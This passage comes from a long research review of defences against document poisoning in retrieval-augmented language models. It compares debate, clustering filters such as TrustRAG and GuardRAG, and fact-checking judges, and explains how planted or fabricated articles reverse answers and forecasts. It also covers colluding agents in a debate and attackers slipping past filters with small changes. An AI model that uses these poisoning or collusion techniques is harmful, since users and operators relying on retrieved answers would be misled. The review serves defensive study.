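| MADAM-RAG debate over ten passages | 56.6% | 45.5% |
| An agent that can search the collection again | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| A program that works through about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 24.4% |

The debate nearly halved the attack success rate, but the agent that could search again reduced it about as much without losing accuracy. When no poisoned documents were planted, the debate still produced hedged answers to 30% of questions and no definite answer to another 12%. Korn's version of the debate may be weaker than the original because it used a different model and let the agents read one another's answers directly instead of a summary.

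The best result for a reader is a correct answer that also points out the contradiction. The debate system was designed to report disagreement, but a language model acting as judge found such answers in only 21.6% of its responses under attack. When people checked a sample of these judgements across all the systems, only about half were right, so the true figure is probably nearer 10%.

Korn ranks giving both claims above refusing to answer, because the reader still sees the correct one. Korn concedes that the ranking could reverse where people may act on any option they see. These tests don't show which ranking is right, because they scored the answers and didn't measure what readers did with them.

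Against a simple attack, letting a planted document into a debate is only slightly riskier than outvoting it. In tests by Yu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against a debate and 14.3% of the time against RobustRAG, which uses voting. But when attackers coordinated several documents, they succeeded against the debate two to three times as often.

Debate also needs an honest majority. In *MADBench* (2026), planted documents succeeded 74% as often against debating agents as against a single agent. But when three of five agents colluded, the group gave wrong answers on 28.3% of the tasks it had previously got right. Only 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer changed it, so the colluding agents seem to have won mainly by outnumbering the others.

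### Fringe claims and false balance

Another worry is that reporting only that "sources disagree" makes one fringe page look as credible as nine sound ones. Reporting how many sources support each claim helps when the lone page is false, but it makes the fire-exit amendment look like a fringe claim unless the answer also gives dates and publishers.

Current models seem more likely to ignore disagreement than to exaggerate it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a response into separate claims and measures the share that some retrieved documents support and others contradict. A lower share is better, and a qualified statement scores better than a flat assertion. In its test, three models wrote short reports on 100 contested topics. Compared with no special instructions, detailed instructions to hedge and report conflicts lowered the share from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4-Mini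 and raised it from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B. The measure may miss some good reporting, because "A reports X; B reports Y" can count as two contested claims.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives some indirect reassurance about false balance. When users sounded sceptical about science, none of the tested models switched to treating both sides as equal, and one asserted the scientific consensus more strongly. But the study varied the user's attitude, not the documents, so a model could still give too much weight to a fringe page in its prompt.

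Too many warnings could also make readers ignore them. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of unambiguous questions. A system that flagged every conflict would put a warning on about a quarter of answers to such questions.

A system can instead report the disagreement to the model, so that it can revise its answer before the reader sees it. Liu and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. The model answered from ten search results, received a list of the conflicts in its answer, and tried again. Accuracy rose for all four models tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained the most, from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that only asked it to consider the evidence carefully reached 86.8%. Where the system found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of the model's 50 wrong answers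 and made 5 of its 171 right answers wrong.

In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing it as illegal too. The method treats all sources as equally reliable, so the claim that appeared on more pages could still determine the answer. Liu and colleagues had a model rate each page's trustworthiness first, but this raised accuracy only from 85.0% to 85.2% for the one model they tested.

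## Do standard tests hide the loss?

Designers of poison filters often report that clean accuracy falls by only a few points. This small drop isn't reassuring, because a language model has already learned a great deal about the subjects that most tests cover and may not need the deleted documents to answer. If a filter deletes every page about the capital of Australia, the model will probably still answer Canberra, and the test will record no loss.

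Memory helps models most with old questions. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the multiple-choice news questions of RealtimeQA without giving it any documents. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply on those from about March 2023 onward, some months before its training data reportedly ended. A set of news questions therefore gradually becomes a memory test as newer models train on the same news. RealtimeQA is also one of the sets on which ReliabilityRAG seemed to cause almost no loss, although how much memory affected that result depends on how old the questions were relative to each model's training data.

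Suppose a test has 100 questions, the retrieved documents answer all of them, and the model can answer 80 without the documents. If a filter deletes the documents for half of the questions, the model still gets about 40 of those 50 right, so accuracy falls from 100% to about 90%. If the 100 questions were about last week's events and the model could answer none of them without the documents, the same filter would cut accuracy from 100% to 50%.

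A better measure compares the filter with a system that has no documents at all. Let M be the accuracy with no documents, U the accuracy with documents and no filter, and D the accuracy with the filter. The share of retrieval's benefit that survives is

(D − M) / (U − M).

For the old questions this is (90 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 50%, and for the new ones it is (50 − 0)/(100 − 0), also 50%. The filter did the same damage in both cases, but the raw drops were 10 and 50 points. The formula assumes that the filter deletes documents equally often for questions the model can answer without them and for questions it can't, and that documents never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Neither assumption is exactly true, so the result is an estimate.

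### How TrustRAG removes documents

The clearest measurements of this effect concern TrustRAG, which Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed for attacks that plant several documents per question. Like CleanBase, it looks for tight groups of similar documents, but it then checks the remaining documents against the model's own knowledge.

1. An algorithm called K-means sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings. It puts each document in the group whose average embedding is nearer, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
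2. The filter measures how alike the documents in a group are, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (with a threshold of 0.85) and the overlap in their wording (with a threshold of 0.25).
3. It removes a group that is too tightly packed. The wording check is there to spare genuine documents that happen to share a group with a single planted one.
4. The language model writes down what it knows about the question in fewer than 50 words, or replies "I don't know".
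5. The model combines this text with the remaining documents. Its instructions are to exclude irrelevant or conflicting documents and favour the most consistent ones.
6. The model reads the combined information alongside its own text, with a warning that the outside information may be unreliable, and gives the best answer it can.

The fire-exit amendment might well survive the clustering because it differs from the other documents. It could still fail at step 5 if the model has memorized the old width.

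K-means always makes two groups, even when every document is genuine. When Zhou and colleagues planted no poisoned documents and switched off the wording check, the clustering stage removed about half of the genuine documents. With the check on, it removed 15% on Natural Questions, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy hardly fell despite these substantial losses.

### Accuracy with no documents at all

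Zhou and colleagues also ran each model without retrieval, and the results help explain why. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when no poisoned documents were planted.

| Test set | Model | No documents | Documents, no filter | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 71 | 82 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 76 | 76 | 84 |
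| MS-MARCO | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 70 | 82 | 82 |
| MS-MARCO | Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 79 | 85 |
| MS-MARCO | GPT-4o | 80 | 81 | 89 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57 | 78 | 78 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 71 | 74 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 64 | 82 | 84 |

On Natural Questions, retrieval changed the score by at most one point. A filter that deleted every document would have looked harmless, so for these models the test is almost useless for detecting whether a filter removes useful documents. The surviving-benefit formula also gives a meaningless result for Llama-3.1-8B, 12/1 or 1,200%, because retrieval provided hardly any benefit in the first place.

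TrustRAG's gain on Natural Questions probably comes mostly from facts the model learned in training. A model may recall more of these facts if it writes out relevant information before answering. In another test, Zhou and colleagues planted five documents per question in a system that retrieves five, leaving few or no genuine documents among those retrieved. Llama-3.1-8B with TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, one percentage point more than with nothing planted.

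HotpotQA is more informative, because retrieval added 18 to 33 points there. TrustRAG matched or beat the unfiltered system with all three models, so by the formula it kept at least 100% of the benefit. Memory may have inflated these scores too, but with Llama-3.1-8B the clustering stage alone scored 70%, against 71% with no filter, even though it had deleted about 18% of the genuine documents. This is good evidence for the defenders' claim that other documents usually make up for a lost one.

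An independent test gave less favourable results. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran seven defences against 13 attacks on Natural Questions. One attack failed because practically none of its planted documents were retrieved, so its results show roughly how much each defence lowers accuracy on its own. The system answered 99% of the questions correctly with no defence, 95% with AstuteRAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. Each question contained an extra phrase meant to trigger the attack, which may have confused some of the defences. The study also found that for most Natural Questions queries, only one of the top five passages gave the correct answer. If a filter deletes that passage, the model has to answer mostly from memory.

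### A test on invented events

Glockner and colleagues built NeoQA so that models could not answer its questions from memory. They had GPT-4o invent 15 series of ten news events, along with the people and organisations involved, and checked the names against Wikipedia. In one series, a blogger named Selvia Renek questions the transparency of a company called Amber Glaze Delights. To keep the stories from following real news, GPT-4o proposed several incompatible next events at each step, and a program picked one at random. GPT-4o then wrote 12 articles about each event, in styles ranging from objective to sensational. Many questions require facts from two events. The majority vote of human annotators matched the answer key on 94% of the 350 items they checked.

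In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used NeoQA to measure how much TrustRAG reduces performance when there is no attack. For each of the 1,157 questions that the 1,440 articles can answer, they retrieved five articles. Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list. They ran the same comparison on HotpotQA. All figures are percentages, and the last row applies the formula above to their results.

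| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 91.48 | 12.78 |
| Accuracy with no documents | 3.28 | 37.20 |
| Accuracy with documents and no filter | 29.13 | 49.10 |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.79 | 43.70 |
| Share of retrieval's benefit that survived | 9.7 | 54.6 |

On NeoQA, the system answered about 337 questions correctly without the TrustRAG filter, 67 with it, and 38 with no documents. TrustRAG kept 8.5% of the documents and 9.7% of the improvement that documents provided, so deletion seems to explain nearly all of the drop in correct answers.

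The HotpotQA result matters more for interpreting older tests. The documents had added 11.9 points to the model's score, and the filter removed almost half of that gain, lowering the score by 5.4 points, from 49.1% to 43.7%. The drop looks modest because the model still answered many questions from memory, as it would have without retrieval.

It's less clear how removing 13% of the documents could eliminate 45% of the benefit. Losing one of the articles that a HotpotQA question depends on can make the others useless. The knowledge check may also have overridden correct documents that survived the clustering.

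Zhou and colleagues tested the same defence with the same model on HotpotQA, and their figures work out to a surviving share of 109%, compared with 55% for Jung and colleagues. The two tests must have differed in questions or scoring, since accuracy without a filter was 71% in one and 49% in the other. Jung and colleagues used 1,000 HotpotQA questions because they found the usual 100 too few for a reliable result, so their figure deserves more weight. However, their main purpose was to present an attack, and TrustRAG was the defence that stopped it best, so they had some interest in showing that TrustRAG lowers accuracy too much.

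### Changing the threshold

To check whether TrustRAG was too strict for NeoQA, Jung and colleagues tried ten similarity thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99, in addition to the 0.88 they used elsewhere. A higher threshold spares more documents, because a group has to be more tightly packed before the filter removes it.

| Threshold | Documents removed | Accuracy | Share of benefit that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
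| 0.10 | 97.93% | 4.84% | 6% |
| 0.40 | 97.93% | 4.32% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 97.10% | 4.75% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 86.81% | 7.69% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 63.87% | 12.62% | 36% |

Even the most lenient setting removed nearly two-thirds of the documents and lost nearly two-thirds of the benefit. It also provided much less protection. Jung and colleagues' attack succeeded on 25% of the questions at a threshold of 0.99, compared with about 10% at 0.10. Adjusting the threshold alone couldn't have fixed TrustRAG on this collection.

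At the usual setting, TrustRAG answered slightly more questions correctly under attack (9.08%) than when nothing was planted (5.79%). It removed 55% of the retrieved documents during the attack. The planted documents probably broke up groups of genuine articles that the filter would otherwise have deleted.

### A correct answer with no evidence left

One of the worked cases for another filter, GuardRAG, shows how memory can hide a deletion. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, also look for tight groups, but their system retrieves ten documents instead of five and removes near-identical copies first. It then groups the rest by distance and gives each group of three or more a suspicion score,

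r × log(n + 1) / (σ + ε),

where r is the similarity between the question and the group's average embedding, n is the number of documents in the group, and σ is their average distance from the group's average. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score. A group scores highly if it is large, closely related to the question and consistent, which is also a fair description of good evidence.

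The question in this case was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted documents named Montgomery County. Four genuine ones supported the correct answer, Lehigh County, and the tenth was a page of apartment rentals.

GuardRAG decides how close documents must be to share a group by measuring each document's distance to its nearest neighbour and finding the largest gap in the sorted distances. Here the gap ran from 0.572 to 0.822, so the system set the limit at the midpoint, 0.697. Nine documents fell into one group, and the filter removed them all, leaving only the apartment listings. The model still answered Lehigh County, almost certainly from what it had learned in training.

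This was a complete success by the usual measures, because the attack failed and the answer was correct. Only the false positive rate would show that the filter had removed four of the five genuine documents. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the answer was gone. If the question had been about last month's fire-exit rule, the model could not have answered correctly from memory.

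The limit was also just below a cut-off of about 0.702. Above that, GuardRAG forms no groups, so a slightly wider gap would have left all ten documents in place, including the five planted ones.

Jiao and colleagues also tested GuardRAG with nothing planted, by adding extra copies of correct passages.

| Retrieved documents | Genuine documents removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.4% | 90% |
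| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 27.2% | 90% |
| With reworded versions of correct passages | 35.6% | 72% |

The near-identical copies raised the false positive rate, but the system lost no answers because the filter mostly removed repeats. The reworded versions passed the duplicate check but formed tight groups, which the filter removed together. Accuracy fell by 18 points, so adding documents that confirmed the correct answer made the system worse. The drop also shows that memory doesn't hide every loss, even on a standard test.

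### What the defenders can reply

Defenders of filtering can fairly object that NeoQA is artificial. One model wrote all the articles, 12 on each event, so genuine documents resemble one another much as planted ones do. A filter that looks for groups of similar machine-written texts was bound to have trouble telling them apart. The test also covered only one defence and one small model, which answered 29% of the questions even without a filter.

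The objection makes the 91% figure a weaker forecast for ordinary collections, but real documents can also be alike. Newspapers reprint the same agency report, and companies write their filings from templates. This similarity may be why TrustRAG's clustering stage removed so much of Kumar and Sahaym's collection of financial reports.

The result may not carry over to other filters that use clustering. Si and colleagues also flag tightly clustered documents, but remove one only if a second filter also flags it. The system in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) groups the retrieved passages before deciding which are planted. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, attacks succeeded 3% of the time with one clustering algorithm, 10% with K-means and 32% with a third. The number of genuine documents removed could vary as widely.

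Consensus filters might do well on NeoQA, because the articles about an event mostly agree and a filter that looks for contradictions would find few. For the same reason, NeoQA is a weak test of whether filters keep correct outliers. TrustRAG deleted most of the articles because they were too similar, whereas a consensus filter deletes the amendment because it differs from the other documents.

Many people ask old, popular questions, which the model can still answer from memory after a filter deletes the relevant documents, although the user loses the source that would have let them check the answer. But retrieval is most valuable when the model doesn't know the answer, and standard tests contain too few such questions to show how filtering affects them.

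A fair test would use real documents from many publishers about events after the model's training ended. Some questions should depend on a single document that contradicts the rest, as the fire-exit amendment does. Testers would run every question without documents, with all the retrieved documents, and with the filter on, using the same filter settings as in the attack tests. For a defence like TrustRAG, the run without documents should also let the model first write down relevant information from its training, since that step alone can raise the score.

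The test would need to record which documents the filter removed and whether any remaining document supports the answer, which would expose cases like Macungie. It would also need more questions than usual. With 100 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, which is large enough to hide the 5.4-point drop on HotpotQA. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about three points.

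## Can a filter tell breaking news from invention?

Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie ran most of that test in November 2026. Their study, *One Fabrication Is Enough*, uses genuine news about events after the models' training, so the training couldn't supply what a filter deleted. The study measures how much fresh news a filter removes, but none of its questions is built around a document that contradicts the rest.

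### Real news with one invented article

The systems in the study read news and make forecasts. Some questions were about how a share price would move over the next few days. Others came from prediction markets, where people bet on sports, politics and economic figures. Zhang and Stadie collected news from nine two-week periods between February and August 2026, split it into 220-word passages, and froze each collection so that no system could look up what happened next. When they asked each model about 20 dated events from 2026 without giving it any documents, every model answered "unknown" to all 20.

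Zhang and Stadie had a model that took no part in the forecasting write a report of an invented event for each of 491 questions. One report said the Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion. One system then changed its forecast for Disney's shares from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall. When an invented article was placed first among five passages, it reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. Few of the forecasting models' written explanations questioned the event. In the simplest systems, 95% relied on it and 6% questioned it.

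Zhang and Stadie tried two defences on the stock questions.

- The passage filter is a knowledge check in which the forecasting model reads each retrieved passage alone, with the current date, and flags those it judges fabricated.
- Split retrieval is a version of RobustRAG. It divides the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each part, and reports the median. One planted article can reach only one of the eight forecasts.

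Both defences worked against a single article. The filter cut forecast reversals from 74% to 23%, and split retrieval cut them from 82% to 14%. The remaining rates are about what chance produces, because some forecasts reverse even when the article never reaches the model.

### Genuine news that the judge called fabricated

The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles (95% confidence interval 99.0% to 100%) and 34.2% of the genuine passages (31.1% to 37.5%). To see how it treated fresh news, Zhang and Stadie replaced the fabricated articles with genuine ones that the system had not retrieved. The filter removed 46.8% of these (39.8% to 53.8%).

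The fresh articles and the other genuine passages came from the same two-week periods, so age can't explain why the fresh articles did worse. They may have reported a specific event more often, which is easier to doubt than background or commentary.

The losses also depend heavily on which model does the judging. In a separate test, four models judged the passages from 195 retrieved sets.

| Model | Fabricated articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
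|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |

Zhang and Stadie's explanation is that a model can't verify an event absent from its training data, so it can't tell a true new story from an invented one. Results on older news fit this explanation. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models only the text of genuine articles from a dataset published in 2020. GPT-5.2 called 12.1% of the hard news and 20.9% of the entertainment news fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 7.4% and 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged very little of either. The comparison with the 2026 study is loose because the models and prompts differ, but most of Lai's rates are far lower.

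Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. None of the models in the table had prior knowledge of the 2026 events, yet one flagged a fifth of the genuine passages and another two-thirds. They seem to differ in how readily they classify unfamiliar events as false. Lai noticed a similar pattern in a sample of 85 wrong verdicts on entertainment news. In 35 of them, the model's stated objection was that claims about someone's private life couldn't be verified, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't make the claims false.

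Prompting may partly correct this habit. When Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news, it corrected 77 of 155 false alarms and caught no fewer fakes. The same prompt did little for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek caught only about half of the fakes with either prompt, so its lower false positive rate may partly reflect a tendency to label stories as real.

A model's verdict on a given article isn't very stable either. Lai reran DeepSeek on 249 genuine articles it had flagged, using the same prompt and the setting meant to minimise randomness, and its verdict changed on 94. A filter built on such a model could delete an article for one user and keep it for the next.

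### Ten fabrications among a thousand articles

Suppose 1,000 fresh articles arrive and 10 of them are fabricated. At the rates that Zhang and Stadie measured:

- the filter removes 99.7% of the 10 fabricated articles, which is practically all of them;
- it removes 46.8% of the 990 genuine articles, which is about 463;
- the other 527 genuine articles get through.

An article the filter flags has about a 2% chance of being fabricated, well below the 10% removal threshold in the earlier worked example. Across the confidence interval, the filter would remove between 394 and 533 genuine articles.

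A flag is weak evidence because it is only 2.1 times as common among fabricated articles as among genuine fresh ones (99.7 divided by 46.8, which is R in Bayes' rule). About 50 of the 1,000 articles would have to be fabricated for a flagged article to reach the 10% threshold, and about 320 for half of the removals to be correct.

The absence of a flag is much stronger evidence. Only 0.3% of the fabricated articles went unflagged, compared with 53.2% of the genuine fresh ones. A system could therefore treat an unflagged article as probably not a complete invention, and a flagged one as merely unconfirmed. This wouldn't help much against genuine articles with one fact changed, since most of those also go unflagged.

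The choice of judge also changes the totals. If the rates in the table held for the same 1,000 articles, GLM-5.3 Flash would remove 9 fabricated articles and 197 genuine ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 would remove all 10 fabricated articles and 674 genuine ones. An operator should prefer the stricter judge only if removing one more fabricated article is worth losing 477 more genuine ones.

One objection is that 1% is too low a base rate for a retrieved set, because an attacker writes an article for a particular question and the search may rank it near the top. If one of five retrieved passages is fabricated, a flagged passage has about a 42% chance of being the fabricated one. But the operator rarely knows which questions attackers have targeted. On an untargeted question, every removal is a mistake, and the filter removes an average of 1.7 of the five passages. An operator could limit this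 loss by running the filter only on questions that someone could profit from distorting, such as those about share prices.

### What the forecasts lost

When no poison was planted, neither defence measurably lowered accuracy. The differences were within six percentage points and the confidence intervals overlapped. This is weak evidence that the deleted news didn't matter, because the forecasts were already so poor that losing useful articles could hardly have made them worse. On the main set of stock questions, the unfiltered systems predicted the direction of the price correctly 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

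Zhang and Stadie therefore also counted how many decisions changed. They read each forecast as "up", "down" or "no call", where "no call" meant that the predicted move was too small to act on. They compared each defended system with a second run of the undefended one, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. The table shows the share of decisions that changed when nothing was planted, with 95% confidence intervals.

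| Defence | Changed by the defence | Changed by a plain re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Passage filter | 27.0% (22.0–32.0) | 18.3% (14.0–23.0) |
| Split retrieval | 21.0% (16.7–25.7) | 8.7% (5.3–12.0) |

So the filter accounts for about 9 points and split retrieval for about 12. The first figure is less certain because its two intervals overlap slightly. On a second set of stock questions, from a public forecasting benchmark, the filter changed only 14.4% of decisions.

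The filter mainly made the system's forecasts less confident. Only 37% of the confident calls made without the filter were still confident calls in the same direction with it. Some of the rest would have changed on any second run, but probably not most, since a re-run changed fewer than one decision in five.

A trader may not mind much if a filter deletes predictions that are right half the time, because they have little value. Someone who asks whether a bridge is open loses more if the filter has deleted the only report of its closure.

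Split retrieval cut the response to a genuine new article by about a third. It and other voting rules treat a first report like a planted article until other outlets repeat the news.

Using both defences together changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a plain re-run. The combined system discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read, and its share of "no call" answers rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 model calls instead of one. Only an operator with its own archive can split it, so a system that searches the open web can use only the filter. Attackers can also get past either defence by slightly changing what they plant.

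### Evidence that models can do better

Despite the judge's high error rate, models can detect differences between invented and genuine news. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one in 94% of the sets, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The models can evidently rank passages by how suspicious they are, but they are bad at setting the threshold for calling one fabricated.

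A filter might use this ability by removing only the most suspicious passage in each set of five. If the 94% held, it would stop nearly all single fabrications. On an ordinary question, where all five passages are genuine, it would still remove one, or 20%, compared with 34% for the yes-or-no judge. If a set contained two planted passages, at least one would stay. The 94% might also fall if the model were not told that one of the passages was fake.

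Writing style can also separate breaking news from invention. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, the fabricated articles were more predictable than genuine news, with a median perplexity of 2.9 compared with 8.9. A threshold that removed 5% of the genuine articles caught every fabricated one. In the batch of 1,000, it would therefore remove all 10 fabrications and about 50 genuine articles, far fewer than the judge's 463. But the result depends on how the attacker's model writes. When Zhang and Stadie ran a detector of machine-written text on their own articles for prediction-market questions, 226 of 230 scored within the normal range for genuine news. A style filter would presumably also remove genuine articles that a newsroom had drafted with AI.

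Stricter relevance filtering seems to increase the share of fabricated articles. *The Corroboration Illusion* had a small model rate articles for relevance from 1 to 6. Fabricated articles, written with the question in mind, averaged 5.8, and genuine ones averaged 3.4. A lenient system kept up to ten articles, about 4.1 of them fabricated, while a stricter one kept up to five, 3.7 of them fabricated.

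The judge could also have a third answer for cases it can't settle. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,392 claims about 737 world news events from November 2025. Models labelled each claim real, fake or ambiguous, using only the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day, or three days after. With the earliest evidence, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims. GPT-5.2 labelled 81% correctly at that stage, but Llama-3.3-70B labelled only 24% correctly because it kept giving definite verdicts. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, so these scores mainly show whether a model can avoid giving a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. With evidence from the day of the headline, GPT-5.2 still labelled 76% correctly. A filter with such a judge could keep the ambiguous articles and mark them as unconfirmed.

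The judge could also be given a search engine, which Zhang and Stadie did not test. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked. Web search improved the verdicts only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. Supplying PolitiFact's own summaries raised the models' average score by 233%, on a measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight. The models could use good evidence when they had it but often failed to find it, and an hour after an event there may be none to find.

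*Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) describes a system that assesses how good the available evidence is before deciding what to rely on. The paper reports substantial gains on emerging news, using a new collection of 3,487 articles published between June 2024 and September 2025.

### Waiting for a second source

A system could instead hold back each new claim until a second source reports it. Zhang and Stadie suggest requiring corroboration from independent sources, as does *The Corroboration Illusion*, but they note that nobody has measured how much genuine news this would discard. Research on journalism and rumours allows a rough estimate of the delay.

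In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) tracked 2.5 million items that French news outlets published online in 2013. They grouped the items into about 25,000 news events and measured how long a second outlet took to cover each one. A second report appeared within 22 minutes for half of the events and within about four minutes for a quarter. Some took much longer, which raised the average to 169 minutes. The wait was longest when an online-only outlet broke the story and shorter when a news agency did, at a median of 11 minutes.

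So the wait is usually short for widely covered news. A rule that required independent confirmation would take longer, since many of the quick follow-ups copied the first report. But these times cover only events that produced more than ten items from at least two outlets, and two-thirds of all items belonged to no such event. Even without the ten-item minimum, 52.8% still belonged to none. Some of these were opinion pieces or features, which may not need corroboration, but many were local stories that no other outlet covered. A corroboration rule might never release a local paper's report that a bridge has closed.

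Xu and colleagues' labels show a similar pattern for major world news. Evidence from three days before the headline could confirm 346 of the true claims. That number rose to 1,404 by the day of the headline and to 1,460 three days later. So nearly all the claims that could be confirmed within three days of the headline could be confirmed on the day itself. But these were trending stories, which get corroborated faster than most.

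Rumours take longer to settle. For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, journalists labelled 330 Twitter conversations about rumours, most of them from major events such as the Charlie Hebdo shooting. They found the rumour true in 159 conversations, false in 68 and unresolved in 103. The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one more than 14. These times cover only rumours for which the journalists could find the post that settled the matter, so typical delays may be longer.

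Because of the gap between true and false rumours, waiting may help a filter tell them apart. Most of the resolved true rumours were confirmed within five hours, so a widely discussed claim that is still unconfirmed after that time is more likely to be false than it was at first. Lack of confirmation is much weaker evidence when nobody else is covering the subject. A system could therefore lower its trust in an unconfirmed claim over time, but only if other outlets would normally have reported it by then.

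The harm from the delay depends on when the user needs the answer. Lai recalls that the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A corroboration rule would have held back a true report for that hour. Few readers would have been harmed, but an hour can matter a lot to someone trading on the news. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a fabricated article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next 7 days and 54% of those for the next 30. If genuine news has the same pattern, it matters most for short-term questions, where a delay also does the most harm.

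## Does agreement among documents show that a claim is true?

Waiting for a second report helps only if the second reporter checked the claim separately, and every filter that counts documents depends on the same condition. Four pages that give the fire-exit width as 80 centimetres are strong evidence if four people each looked up the current rule, but much weaker evidence if three of the writers copied the fourth.

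### When a majority is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. His jury theorem assumes a question with two possible answers and voters who judge independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and adding voters brings its chance of being right closer to 100%. If the chance is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

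Suppose five independent sources are each right 70% of the time.

- All five are right 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of the time.
- Exactly four are right 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0% of the time.
- Exactly three are right 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9% of the time.

The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. If four of the sources copied the fifth, all five are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as the original alone. Three documents with the same origin are enough to remove the benefit, because they outvote the other two. If each source is right only 40% of the time, as outdated pages may well be on a question about a recent change, the majority of five independent sources is right only 32% of the time.

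The same arithmetic applies to a four-to-one split. If 80 and 90 centimetres were initially equally likely, each independent source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The dissenting source cancels one of the four, so the odds in favour of the majority are (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the four are copies of one page, there is only one independent source on each side and the probability is 50%, but a filter that only counts documents treats both cases alike.

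Documents can share an origin without copying one another. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, cites a 2004 model by Dietrich and List in which all the jurors judge from the same body of evidence. Adding jurors can't correct that evidence, and if it is misleading, even perfectly competent jurors go wrong. The old fire-exit pages may have gone wrong in this way, with each writer reading the regulation carefully but in the edition that came before the amendment.

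Most real sources fall somewhere between copies and strangers. If the errors of k sources follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ with one another, the sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten language models that judged answers, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. A group of 16 was worth about 4.7. An operator who adds more and more models to a filter's voting panel will soon get very little for the extra cost.

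### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Truth discovery is a branch of database research on how to work out which of several conflicting sources is right. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how it could detect copying. Two good sources will often agree because both are right, so their agreement on true facts is little evidence that one copied the other. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong and independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

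Suppose two sources each get 20% of facts wrong, every fact has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its facts from the other source. (These rates are invented.)

- Independent sources both give the right answer 64% of the time, and a copier and its original do so 77% of the time. A shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely under copying.
- Independent sources give the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time, and a copier and its original do so 16% of the time. A shared mistake is about 40 times as likely under copying.

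Using this requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which is what the program is meant to determine. The program therefore starts with a guess at the correct answers, estimates each source's accuracy and the chance that it copied, gives likely copiers less weight, and counts the votes again. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

The method needs sources that overlap on many facts, and planted pages on new websites may have no other facts to compare. It works best when each fact has many possible wrong answers. With only one, a shared mistake is about 4 times as likely if the sources copied as if they worked independently, instead of 40 times. The mistakes also must not have a common cause other than copying. Honest pages can share an outdated figure, for example, because it used to be right. Bookshop catalogues come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but ten passages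 about one fire-exit rule do not.

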